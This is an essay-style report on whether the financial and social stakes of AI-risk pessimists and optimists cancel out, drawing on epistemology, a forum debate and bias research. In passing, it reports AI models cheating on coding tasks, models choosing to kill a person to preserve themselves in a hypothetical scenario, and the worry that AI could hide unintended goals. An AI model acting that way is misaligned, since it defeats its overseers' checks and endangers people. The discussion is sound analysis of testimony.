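# Whether conflicts of interest on opposing sides of AI risk cancel out

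## What the cancellation argument says

The cancellation argument concerns testimony about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. This report calls people who rate that risk high pessimists and people who rate it low optimists, whatever their temperament. Both groups have money, careers and reputations at stake in what they say. Some listeners conclude that the two sets of interests cancel out, so they can ignore interests altogether.

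A dispute in September and October 2026 showed the interests on both sides. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and wrote that AI firms were "gambling with our lives". Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Critics called the warnings a sales pitch. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of doom helps to sell the technology, "intentional or not", while Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are both considering stock market listings. Defenders answered that the doubters have stakes too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, linked much of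 the campaign against the warnings to accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House, and wrote that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

### Why a listener looks at interests at all

The technical case depends on questions such as whether training can leave a system with a goal that nobody intended, and whether the system could then hide it. Hubinger thinks the danger is real and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for systems far more capable than humans. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. Most people who followed this exchange lacked the training to judge who was right, but they could find out a speaker's employer and shareholdings within minutes.

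Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard philosophical form. A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other on a question where the novice has no opinion worth relying on. Many of the statements in the experts' arguments are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify trusting one expert more than the other:

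- the arguments each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can check a forecast that only an expert could make, such as the date of an eclipse, once the day arrives. Extinction forecasts are poorly suited to this test. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if ten years pass without it, that does not show that a forecast of 10 percent was wrong. Speakers also make nearer-term predictions that listeners could check, but few listeners have done so. Interests are easier to look up, and Goldman notes that they are often among the more accessible facts about an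 expert.

Goldman claims only that a novice may justifiably trust one expert more than a rival if the novice has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other basis for preferring either. An interest can make testimony less accurate even when the expert is sincere. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly has an economic reason to give strong testimony in each new trial, since her reputation depends on it. Goldman also cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. The comparison does not establish why. The companies may have distorted the conclusions, or they may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already had good reason to think promising.

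Goldman gives two sentences to the case that matters for AI, in which both experts have interests that compromise their credibility. He says this happens often, but that where there is a "non-negligible difference" between the experts, the novice may use it. He does not say what the novice should do when the difference is negligible. The cancellation argument adds the claim that opposed interests then cancel, which Goldman does not make.

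Goldman considers a bias shared across a whole discipline or research group more serious than the influence of an individual's pay. Excluding certain viewpoints can cause a community to miss the significance of some of the evidence. Competition with neighbouring fields for funds can also create bias, since researchers may habitually overstate to outsiders how much their evidence proves, or apply lax standards to their own results. When most members of a field share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a novice will have a hard time noticing the problem. A listener who only compared one pessimist's salary with one optimist's would miss this kind of bias.

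Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts Goldman's five criteria but denies that novices can apply them well enough to work out whom to trust when they are unsure. For instance, judging whether agreement among scientists is suitably independent takes expertise, because it requires knowing how much scientists in that field properly rely on one another. The same objection applies to conflicts of interest. Anyone can learn that a speaker holds shares, but it is much harder to tell how far the shares have moved the speaker's judgement. The cancellation argument requires at least a comparison of how far interests have moved judgement on each side.

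### Stakes, conflicts, bias and discounts

A *stake* is the difference, in money, standing or belonging, between what a speaker gains by saying one thing and what they gain by saying the opposite. A researcher who would keep a very large salary whatever she said about extinction has no financial stake in the answer, though she may lose friends over it. According to Constantin, Coxon told an interviewer that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. If so, he gave up one stake, but he may have gained another. The newsletter Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though it adds that this does not invalidate the warnings.

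A *conflict of interest* is a stake that could distort a judgement the speaker is supposed to base on evidence. Finding one does not show that the judgement was distorted. *Bias* is the distortion itself, a systematic gap between what a speaker reports and what their evidence supports. It does not require bad faith. Seymour, who regards the extinction warnings as hype, says in Jacobin that he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe them.

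People's beliefs can also match their interests because of *selection*, which means that people take a job or join a camp because of what they already believe. Someone who fears AI joins a safety team, and someone who thinks the fear is silly founds a company. Each then earns a living from an opinion they already held. Defenders of the warnings emphasize this, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* traces the fears of several company leaders to years before they had AI companies.

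A *prior* is the listener's estimate before counting the testimony in question. A *discount* is any correction the listener makes to testimony because of the speaker's stake. The listener can shift the speaker's figure, or keep the figure and give it less weight.

### Three claims under one name

"They all have an angle" can mean at least three things. An example of a house sale can distinguish them. Suppose a lender wants to know what a house is worth before granting a mortgage. The seller's agent values it at £460,000 and the buyer's agent at £400,000. The lender's prior is £450,000, based on its own record of the sale of a similar house nearby.

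The *netting claim* is that the two biases are equal and opposite, so the average of the raw reports needs no correction. A lender who accepts it records that average, £430,000.

The *parity claim* is that both agents have comparable stakes, so their stakes give no reason to believe one over the other. The claim doesn't give the lender a valuation, so the lender sets the agents' fees aside and looks at the other evidence. If the buyer's agent has enclosed a surveyor's report on a failing roof and the seller's agent has enclosed nothing, the lender can accept the parity claim and still settle on a figure close to £400,000.

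The *dismissal claim* is that both agents are compromised, so the lender can ignore what they said and leave the figure at £450,000.

Parity implies neither netting nor dismissal. Two agents with identical fees can have different biases, because one worries more about later complaints or has more scruples. Netting and dismissal exclude each other in practice, since a lender cannot both average the reports and throw them away. Dismissal, unlike the other two claims, also requires that a compromised report be worthless. That is doubtful even for estate agents. Both would have given higher figures if the house had another storey, so their figures depend on the house as well as on their fees.

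Dismissing both sides has another problem, which is easy to miss because doing nothing feels neutral. The listener is left with a prior that itself came from earlier sources. If the seller's agent supplied the £450,000 figure in the file last year, a lender who ignores both agents is still following one of them. Likewise, a person who ignores everyone in the AI dispute goes on believing whatever earlier headlines, advertisements and films suggested.

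Under netting, a listener would average the pessimists' and optimists' estimates about AI as they stand. Under parity, the listener would go back to arguments, evidence and track records, and under dismissal, the listener could carry on as before. Johnston's remark about accusers and targets comes closest to parity. He also writes that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, and he never proposes that readers average the two sides or stop listening to them.

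### When two biases cancel

Of the three, only netting makes a claim precise enough for arithmetic. The simplest model treats a report as the truth plus a bias plus noise:

r = t + b + e

Here r is the figure the speaker gives, t is the true value, b is the speaker's bias and e is noise, meaning honest error with no tendency in either direction. Give the two camps the labels 1 and 2, and let the listener put weights w1 and w2 on their reports, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average is then

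w1·r1 + w2·r2 = t + (w1·b1 + w2·b2) + (w1·e1 + w2·e2)

Noise tends to shrink as the listener adds independent reports. Bias does not shrink, however many reports come in from the same two camps in the same proportions. It vanishes from the average only if

w1·b1 + w2·b2 = 0

In the house example, ignoring noise, the seller's agent reports £460,000 and the buyer's agent reports £400,000. If the true value is £430,000, their biases are +£30,000 and −£30,000, so they cancel and the equally weighted average is correct. If the true value is £420,000, the biases are +£40,000 and −£20,000, and the average of £430,000 is £10,000 too high. The lender sees the same two reports in either case. The gap between them shows that the biases are £60,000 apart, but the reports contain no information about the sum of the biases, which must be zero for them to cancel. Anyone who claims that the biases cancel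 therefore needs information about the agents from another source.

The condition also requires the biases to point in opposite directions, which the agents' job titles don't guarantee. If the buyer's agent earns a percentage of the sale price, she benefits from a higher price, whatever her client wants. Suppose the true value is £420,000 and the agents' biases are +£40,000 and +£10,000. They report £460,000 and £430,000, and any average with weights between 0 and 1 is at least £10,000 too high. Goldman's field-wide bias has the same effect, because averaging doesn't remove an error that both camps share. The AI dispute may contain such a bias. If, as Serazio argues, the companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, then alarmed and enthusiastic employees both have a stake in its seeming powerful. Their biases about how powerful AI will become could well point in the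 same direction.

The biases must also be equal in size after weighting, and the listener sets the weights. With biases of +£40,000 and −£20,000, a lender who gives the seller's agent one third of the weight and the buyer's agent two thirds gets £420,000, which is correct. But to choose those weights, the lender must already know that one bias is twice the other. Equal biases also fail to cancel if the weights are uneven. If the true value is again £430,000 and each agent is off by £30,000, two seller's agents say £460,000 and one buyer's agent says £400,000, so a lender who averages all three gets £440,000. This happens even if the second seller's agent merely repeats the first, although Goldman shows that such repetition adds no evidence. People who follow a public dispute seldom choose their weights carefully. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, and anyone who reads mainly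 about him has unintentionally put most of the weight on one camp.

Finally, both reports must be on a common scale. If the seller's agent has valued the house with the adjoining field and the buyer's agent has valued it without, part of the £60,000 difference is the value of the field, and averaging the two figures makes no sense. Speakers on AI risk often differ in this way. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey in which over half of the AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a broader outcome. The same article gives no number for its best-known optimist, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and reports only that he says he isn't worried. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable", and if that is right, there are no figures to average. Even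 when both sides give percentages for the same event, the limits of the scale can make their possible errors unequal. If the true risk is 5 percent, an optimist can understate it by at most 5 points, while a pessimist can overstate it by up to 95.

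## The case that the interests cancel

People who say that the interests cancel are often answering an accusation against one side. One such exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members want to slow AI development or reduce its risks. It followed an essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained with anything like current methods would have preferences alien to ours, and that once it became more powerful than humans, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

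Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They call a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning no observation available now could count against it. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy.

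### The exchange on the forum

In January 2026, Nick Laing commented on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that its arguments were reasonable but he found it hard to read them in good faith because the authors' business was to accelerate AI. He said he would take the same arguments more seriously from researchers or philosophers who did not run such a company.

Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged another member to share the essay, answered that this logic "cuts both ways". MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares, and it would probably lose its donations if they announced that extinction was very unlikely. Bouchard later asked, "why only accuse one side of motivated reasoning?" Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. Bouchard wrote that both sides deserved the benefit of the doubt, since nobody could know whether money had shaped either side's beliefs, and was not accusing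 MIRI of motivated reasoning.

Laing accepted that this was a fair point but still wanted an exception for extreme cases, in which he included tobacco companies, government propaganda and companies that accelerate AI. Bouchard replied that the case against tobacco companies rests on expert agreement that tobacco is harmful and on the industry's documented history of deception, not on guesses about motives. In Bouchard's view, AI companies as a group have no comparable record, and a listener who treated them like tobacco companies would have to disregard most of the people who understand the technology.

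Other members, including Thomas Kwa, objected that the founders of a successful start-up stand to gain far more than MIRI pays its staff. Bouchard's reply to Laing could still hold if the stakes are unequal, because it needs only the weaker point that a listener who distrusts one side for being paid has to explain why the other side's pay doesn't matter.

### Accusations that anyone can make

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander makes a general case against accusations of bias. He first argues that anyone can find a bias behind any opinion. A liberal could dismiss Alexander as a well-off straight white man, and a conservative could dismiss him as an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People might support colonizing the moon because they grew up on science fiction or because aerospace companies lobby for contracts, and they might oppose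 it out of "hidebound Luddite-ism". Alexander then asks whether he has discovered that last bias or only given opposition to technology an insulting name.

He adds that people mainly notice the biases that work against their own side. Experimenters showed a video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, intended to be neutral, to supporters of each side, and each group thought it favoured the other. A listener's judgement of which camp in the AI dispute has worse motives may therefore depend mostly on which camp the listener already prefers.

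It is also unclear whether a stake should count for or against what someone says. In a debate about cutting teachers' pay, a teacher has more at stake than a plumber but may also know more about schools. Alexander's extreme case is a medieval king debating with a Jew whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has by far the larger stake, and it would be wrong to discount what he says for that reason. Alexander expects that, without a clear rule, people will call a stake "insight" when their own side has it and "bias" when the other side does. People can do the same with an AI company employee, who has shares in the company and has also worked with systems that outsiders have not seen.

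The writer C. S. Lewis described a related mistake in the 1940s and called it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his mother answer his father's argument about geometry by telling him that he says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need not refute an opponent, and can simply assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he became so silly. Lewis insisted that a critic must show that a person is wrong before explaining why. In his example, a man has done his accounts and believes that he has a large bank balance. Studying the man's psychology will not reveal whether the belief is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the sums, and if they are wrong, the man's wishes may help to explain the error.

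Laing did not quite commit Bulver's mistake. He rejected the essay's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares present no meaningful empirical evidence by giving examples of AI systems behaving badly. He brought up the essay authors' business to explain why he could not trust them, which is a different complaint. Lewis's rule applies to arguments, which should be judged the same way whoever gives them. It does not cover how much weight to give testimony, and a reader who takes a technical claim on an author's word needs to know whether the author is reliable.

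Alexander still thinks it is fair to mention a bias when this gives the other person surprising information, such as the fact that a drug's manufacturer ran the study in its favour. He also allows it when someone can quantify the bias or when a less biased source is available. Laing's complaint does poorly on the first two tests, since Mechanize announces its goal openly and nobody in the thread measured how far that goal had affected its founders' judgement. It does better on the third, because Laing named the kind of author he would prefer, and Bouchard mentions one, the academic philosopher David Thorstad, who was writing a series of responses to the book.

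### What it takes to dismiss a dissenter

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, works out what a person must know to dismiss someone who disagrees. He examines the argument that if a thinker is biased about some claim, we should put less confidence in what that thinker reports about it. He accepts this inference because a biased person can be right in a particular case but is less reliable in general. It is harder to get good reasons for believing that the thinker is biased, and Ballantyne tests four strategies for doing so.

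The crudest strategy Ballantyne describes is what he calls the *Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy*. Someone using it reasons, "I am right, so my opponent is wrong. She has the same evidence, is as clever as I am and has not simply slipped up, so she must be biased." This is close to Bulver's method. Ballantyne rejects the strategy, which would let anyone dismiss anyone, including people who know far more about the subject.

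A better strategy is to infer bias when someone rejects an answer that the evidence compels. Some members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space and still believe the earth is flat, so bias is a reasonable explanation. Ballantyne thinks this strategy also works against scientists with oil industry funding who deny well-supported claims about climate change. But he says people rarely have such strong evidence in the disagreements they care about. In the AI dispute, Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics at Mechanize disagree even about what the behaviour of existing systems is evidence for.

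Someone using the *Self-Exculpating Strategy* reasons that one of the two people disagreeing must be biased and that they themselves are not, so the other person must be. Ballantyne's example is the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he believed he had more self-knowledge than many other academics and could therefore partly discount their disagreement.

The strategy closest to Laing's is the *Biasing-Factor-Attribution Strategy*. Suppose you have just heard a school music contest and are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you says the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct, because you know that parents tend to overrate their children. Ballantyne, who takes the case from the philosopher David Christensen, says that the accuser needs reasons to accept three things:

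- some factor tends to bias judgements on this question
- the factor is present in the person who disagrees
- the accuser knows of no "enlightening" factor, meaning one that tends to offset the bias.

The third condition matters because Aksel's father might also be a professional judge of school music contests, trained to avoid bias towards his own students. In that case, knowing that he is the father would not be enough to conclude that he is biased.

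Both sides of the forum exchange offered possible enlightening factors. Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, partly to give him enough savings to feel freer to change his mind. Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, wrote that he was one of very few people who had both studied the arguments for AI risk in depth and worked to accelerate AI, and that he had held his views before he could profit much from them. None of this shows that either man is unbiased. Savings don't protect someone who changes his mind from losing standing among his followers, for example. But the strategy requires an accuser to look for such facts.

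Ballantyne thinks that accusers seldom look for enlightening factors. A person can meet the third condition just by staying ignorant, so he suggests a fourth, that the accuser has searched adequately for such factors. People tend to assume that they see the world as it is, and so that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. They then search for the cause of the bias but not for anything that might offset it.

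The strategy also fails if the accuser has a similar source of bias. Vasco Grilo, who had shared the essay on the forum, pointed out in reply to Laing that people invested in slowing AI down, including many effective altruists, will also be happier if they win more resources for their goals. Barnett went further and argued that money matters less than people think, and that the views of one's social group matter far more. If he is right, unpaid readers also have a stake, whether their social group fears AI or finds that fear ridiculous.

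Accusers cannot rely on introspection to tell whether they are biased themselves. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair judgement. An impaired pilot's reasoning usually seems sound to her, so rechecking her fuel calculation does not help. She needs an independent test, such as an oxygen detector. People who suspect themselves of bias have no test as good. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but this can backfire and leave people more convinced of it.

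### The bias blind spot

Ballantyne relies on psychological research into the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the idea in 2002. They gave people short descriptions of biases and asked them to rate how susceptible they and others were, with "others" being groups such as the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. On the whole, people rated themselves as less susceptible. In 2021, another team replicated effects from this work in preregistered experiments.

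Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran a similar test with 653 adult citizens of Canada or the United States. Each participant read descriptions of seven of fourteen biases and rated how much they showed each one themselves, and how much the average survey respondent did, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). The average rating was 4.73 for others and 4.20 for the self, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Others were rated higher on all fourteen biases. For self-interest bias, the one closest to the AI dispute, the average ratings were 5.08 for others and 4.66 for the self, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

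These results fit the claim that people apply different standards to themselves. An individual who claims to be less biased than average may be correct, but a whole sample cannot be less biased than its own average member. Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. Mandel and colleagues cite studies in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem in other forensic experts but much less so in their own judgements. They also describe a 2012 study in which people's performance on tests of actual bias was generally unrelated to the size of their blind spot, so those who claimed the greatest immunity were not noticeably less biased.

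The cause is less certain. The usual explanation is that people look inward when they judge themselves and look at behaviour when they judge others, and most biases can't be seen by looking inward. Mandel and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the questions themselves produce much of the effect. The descriptions tell participants that people in general show a certain bias. A participant who believes this will give the average respondent a high rating, but has learned nothing about herself. The answers fitted this explanation. About 74 percent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale on average, compared with about 50 percent for themselves, and self-ratings varied more. Across the two experiments, this explanation received more support than the others they tested.

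If the rival explanation is right, the questionnaire produced part of the blind spot, and Ballantyne's argument loses some of its support. But he also describes an experiment in which American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to the president than students who agreed with it. Both groups were judging the same man, so the wording of a general description is less likely to explain the difference. Similarly, in the AI dispute, the people who notice that an author is paid are often those who reject the author's conclusion.

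The argument is also limited in scope, because Ballantyne is writing mainly about people who already hold a view and want to protect it from those who disagree. A listener with no view on AI risk has less to protect and may be better placed to compare the two camps' interests. Such a listener would still need a reliable theory of which interests distort judgement, and Ballantyne cites evidence that ordinary theories are sometimes too cynical, leading people to expect more bias in others than there is.

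### Why parity does not lead to netting

These arguments give good support to the parity claim's practical conclusion, that a listener should not favour one camp because of the other's stakes. They give less support to its premise that the stakes are comparable. Bouchard showed that both sides have stakes, Alexander that critics can name biases in any direction, and Ballantyne that we are often bad at judging how biased others are. All of this could be true even if one camp's stakes were ten times the other's. Good evidence of such a difference would at least partly meet the objection that accusers usually lack the evidence.

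The netting claim needs much more support, because it holds only if the weighted biases add up to zero. The arguments for parity are that the listener does not know how large the biases are, which does not show that they add up to zero.

The earlier example of the lender shows the difference. The seller's agent says £460,000 and the buyer's agent says £400,000. If the lender knows only that each agent has shifted the figure by at least £10,000 in their own client's favour, and we ignore honest error, the true value could be anything from £410,000 to £450,000. The lender has no evidence that the house is worth the midpoint, £430,000, rather than £415,000. The midpoint may still be the fairest guess when there is no reason to think either agent worse than the other, as a supporter of netting might argue, but it could be wrong by up to £20,000 in either direction, so the lender should not lend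 as if the agents' biases had disappeared.

Even the midpoint between two probability estimates is ambiguous. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and an optimist puts it at 1 percent. If they are wrong by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions, the answer is 25.5 percent. If they have instead distorted the odds by the same factor, the answer is roughly 9 percent, because the pessimist's odds are 1 to 1, the optimist's are 1 to 99, and odds of about 1 to 10 differ from each by the same factor. Both calculations treat the two camps equally, but their answers differ by a factor of nearly three, and the parity claim doesn't specify which one to use.

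These arguments also don't justify ignoring everyone. Ballantyne concludes that if we often lack good grounds for dismissing people who disagree with us, their disagreement still counts, and we should be less confident in our controversial opinions. An optimist who accepts his argument has to take Yudkowsky's warnings more seriously, and a pessimist has to do the same with the essay from Mechanize.

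### Judging the arguments instead

Someone who accepts parity will usually advise the listener to ignore motives and judge the arguments. Grilo gave Laing this advice, while agreeing that the arguments were hard to assess, and Alexander also thinks that discussing the question is more useful than discussing bias. The advice seems useless for many listeners, because they turned to experts when they couldn't judge the arguments themselves. Ballantyne recognizes part of the difficulty when he says that a person who tried to check every piece of testimony would be hopelessly bogged down, and that judging a source to be biased is a quick way to move on.

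Most readers have no way to tell who is right about a central disagreement in the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains very little information compared with a brain. Gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, adjusts every parameter in the network, so they expect a much closer match between the training and the resulting behaviour. One commenter objected that developers' control is actually coarse, because they reach all those parameters only through a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both of which could fit into DNA.

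The best reply is that a novice can judge the case in parts, some of which require no technical training. One is the claim, which Laing called false, that Yudkowsky and Soares never present any meaningful empirical evidence. Anyone who reads the essay can see that it also lists six lines of evidence from the book's online appendix, including an AI model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and several that chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves. So the disagreement is about what this evidence supports. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives, while their critics say that cheating and self-preservation are thoroughly human.

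Another commenter, Tristan Katz, then asked why the drives had to be alien, since a single human with superhuman intelligence might also be disastrous for everyone else. Bouchard answered that this was a different argument from the one in the book. A careful reader with no knowledge of machine learning can follow this discussion and see that the critics could be right about alien drives without having shown that powerful AI is safe. The discussion doesn't settle how great the risk is, but the reader learns more from it than from the authors' finances.

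The second part of the reply is that motives are no easier to judge than arguments. Levy's objection to Goldman applies here. To tell how far founding an automation company has affected Barnett's view of gradient descent, a novice would need to know how strongly such stakes usually distort technical judgements and whether anything offsets them in Barnett's case. A novice who turns to motives because the arguments are too difficult has replaced one question he can't answer with another, which feels easier because everyone has opinions about other people's motives.

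Interests can still help a novice decide whom to trust. When a drug company has paid for a study and an independent laboratory has repeated it, Alexander agrees that readers should prefer the laboratory, which they can do without understanding any pharmacology. Similarly, people who cannot check Lewis's bank balance themselves can ask an accountant to do it, and would be sensible to choose one whose fee does not depend on the answer.

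## The case that the stakes are unequal, and in which direction

The parity claim depends on the two camps having comparable stakes. Critics dispute this for opposite reasons. Some think optimists have far more to gain, because building AI pays much better than warning about it. Others think alarm is the more profitable message, both for AI companies and for the people who leave them to warn the public.

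### What a speaker would lose by changing position

The forum exchange about Mechanize was partly about pay. Bouchard wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion, did not dispute his figure. As a US charity, MIRI has to disclose its leaders' pay in public tax returns. Mechanize, a private company, does not, and Thomas Kwa could only estimate that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. People who rely on published figures will therefore know more about the pessimists' financial interests than the optimists'.

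Bouchard argued that MIRI's leaders had, if anything, the stronger financial motive. Bouchard thought their experience would be of little use elsewhere, so they depend on donors who fear AI, whereas the founders of Mechanize could take their technical skills into safety research. Other members thought the MIRI leaders had much better job options than Bouchard suggested. Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI. Kwa put the starting salary of a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which works on severe risks from its models, at $310,000 to $460,000, probably with another $500,000 in equity. Barnett himself guessed that Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 a year in work unrelated to AI risk. He also accepted that he stood to profit far more from his own views than Yudkowsky did from his.

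The debate should focus on outside offers, because what a speaker would lose by changing position depends on his next best option as well as his present pay. The invented figures below compare a researcher at a nonprofit that warns about AI with the founder of an AI start-up over five years. The founder has a 2 percent chance of ending up with shares worth $1 billion, an average of $20 million, and would lose the shares by leaving.

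| | Nonprofit researcher | Start-up founder |
|---|---|---|
| Present salary, per year | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Best salary after changing position, per year | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Salary lost over five years | $0 | −$1.75 million (a gain) |
| Equity lost | $0 | $20 million |
| Financial stake | $0 | $18.25 million |

The researcher earns four times as much as the founder and has no financial stake in the answer. If Bouchard is right about outside offers and the researcher could earn only $150,000 elsewhere, the researcher's stake rises to $2.25 million, about an eighth of the founder's. The ranking depends heavily on what the shares are worth. If the founder's chance of success were below 0.4 percent, a researcher with the $150,000 offer would have the larger stake.

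The stakes also depend on how much more money matters to people who already have plenty. Bouchard asked whether AI researchers who have received their first $5 million are then free to form unmotivated opinions. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth matters about equally to a person. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes about ten doublings, so a founder with a 2 percent chance of doing so stands to gain only a fifth of a doubling in expectation. A researcher without a good outside offer whose income fell from $600,000 to $150,000 would lose two doublings, and so has more at stake than the founder on this scale. The assumption probably understates how much founders value the prize, since few people would start companies if they valued the shares so little, but a large difference in dollars need not mean a large difference in motive.

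Yudkowsky also argued that he could change his mind without losing his job, since he had already kept it through two sharp changes to MIRI's mission. In 2001 he told MIRI's main funder, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on safety would not finish in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the public instead. The first change shows that a donor can accept bad news about the goal they are funding. But both changes moved MIRI towards greater alarm, and nobody has seen how its present donors would react to a move towards less.

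### Friends as well as money

If Barnett is right that people's social groups sway them more than money does, these sums matter less. His example is billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. He draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that one person's advocacy hardly ever decides a policy. Suppose a new tax would cost a billionaire $100 million, and her support has a one in a million chance of getting it passed. Supporting it then costs her $100 on average, while her friends' approval or disapproval is immediate, so she has little financial reason not to adopt their views.

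Barnett applied the same reasoning to himself, arguing that time spent building Mechanize would make him far richer than time spent writing essays about AI risk. He added that if he had wanted to protect his interests, he could have said nothing.

This works less well for people whose statements can affect their business. If the founder of an AI company announced that such companies should not exist, employees and investors could leave within days. Another forum member objected that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception to keep a coherent account of one's own life, and that people will give up a good deal to keep that account. A founder who automates other people's work has a motive to believe that automating it is harmless, even if he never earns anything by saying so.

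Barnett's argument weakens the case that optimists are more compromised, because it makes the difference in money a weaker sign of bias. It doesn't show that the social stakes are equal. An effective altruist who stopped fearing AI and a start-up founder who began to fear it might both lose friends, and nobody in the exchange tried to estimate who would lose more.

### What the owner of an AI company can afford to say

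Suspicion of optimists' interests predates the current AI fortunes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed the reasons people doubt that AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who takes the danger seriously, called the doubters "very smart, ethical human beings", but he thought many of them had a conflict of interest that any ethics panel would flag. Their careers, funding, reputations and stock options depended on the unobstructed development of AI, and they could reasonably fear that one concession about safety would lead to others, and eventually to a moratorium or a ban. He compared them to tobacco companies that vouched for cigarettes and oil companies that denied climate change, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He also reported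 that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI was published, some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they were worried about its effect on research funding.

By 2026, at least one major shareholder in an AI company had said that AI might destroy humanity and had kept his shares, although Yampolskiy's argument suggests that the people with the most equity in AI should be the most reluctant to call it dangerous. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, he and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

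He would lose much more by saying that his own company should stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the company would let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but would slow down only if the whole industry did. By his reading, it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to improve AI. One would expect this both from a company that sincerely fears an uncontrolled race and from one that is protecting its position.

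Equity therefore seems to bias an owner's judgment about whether to keep building more than his estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. An owner who gives a high probability of catastrophe must explain why he keeps building, and his interests could distort that explanation. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks the leading companies' main reason is "If we don't build it, someone else will". A listener worried about bias might examine that belief more closely than the estimates of 10 or 25 percent.

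The same point applies to optimists like Barnett. He noted that he could have founded a company that was branded as safety-focused but worked on making AI more capable, as he thinks many others have done. If so, his financial interest is in AI being built, and he didn't need to call AI safe to profit from it.

The wealth of Anthropic's founders shows how large their financial stakes could be, but not which way those stakes push them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* values each co-founder's holding at over $20 billion and reports that they have pledged to give 80 percent of it to charity. If a founder's statement moved the share price by 5 percent, a $20 billion holding would change in value by $1 billion, including $200 million of the part the founder intends to keep. That is a very large reason to stay calm in public if warnings lower the price, or to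 sound the alarm if they raise it.

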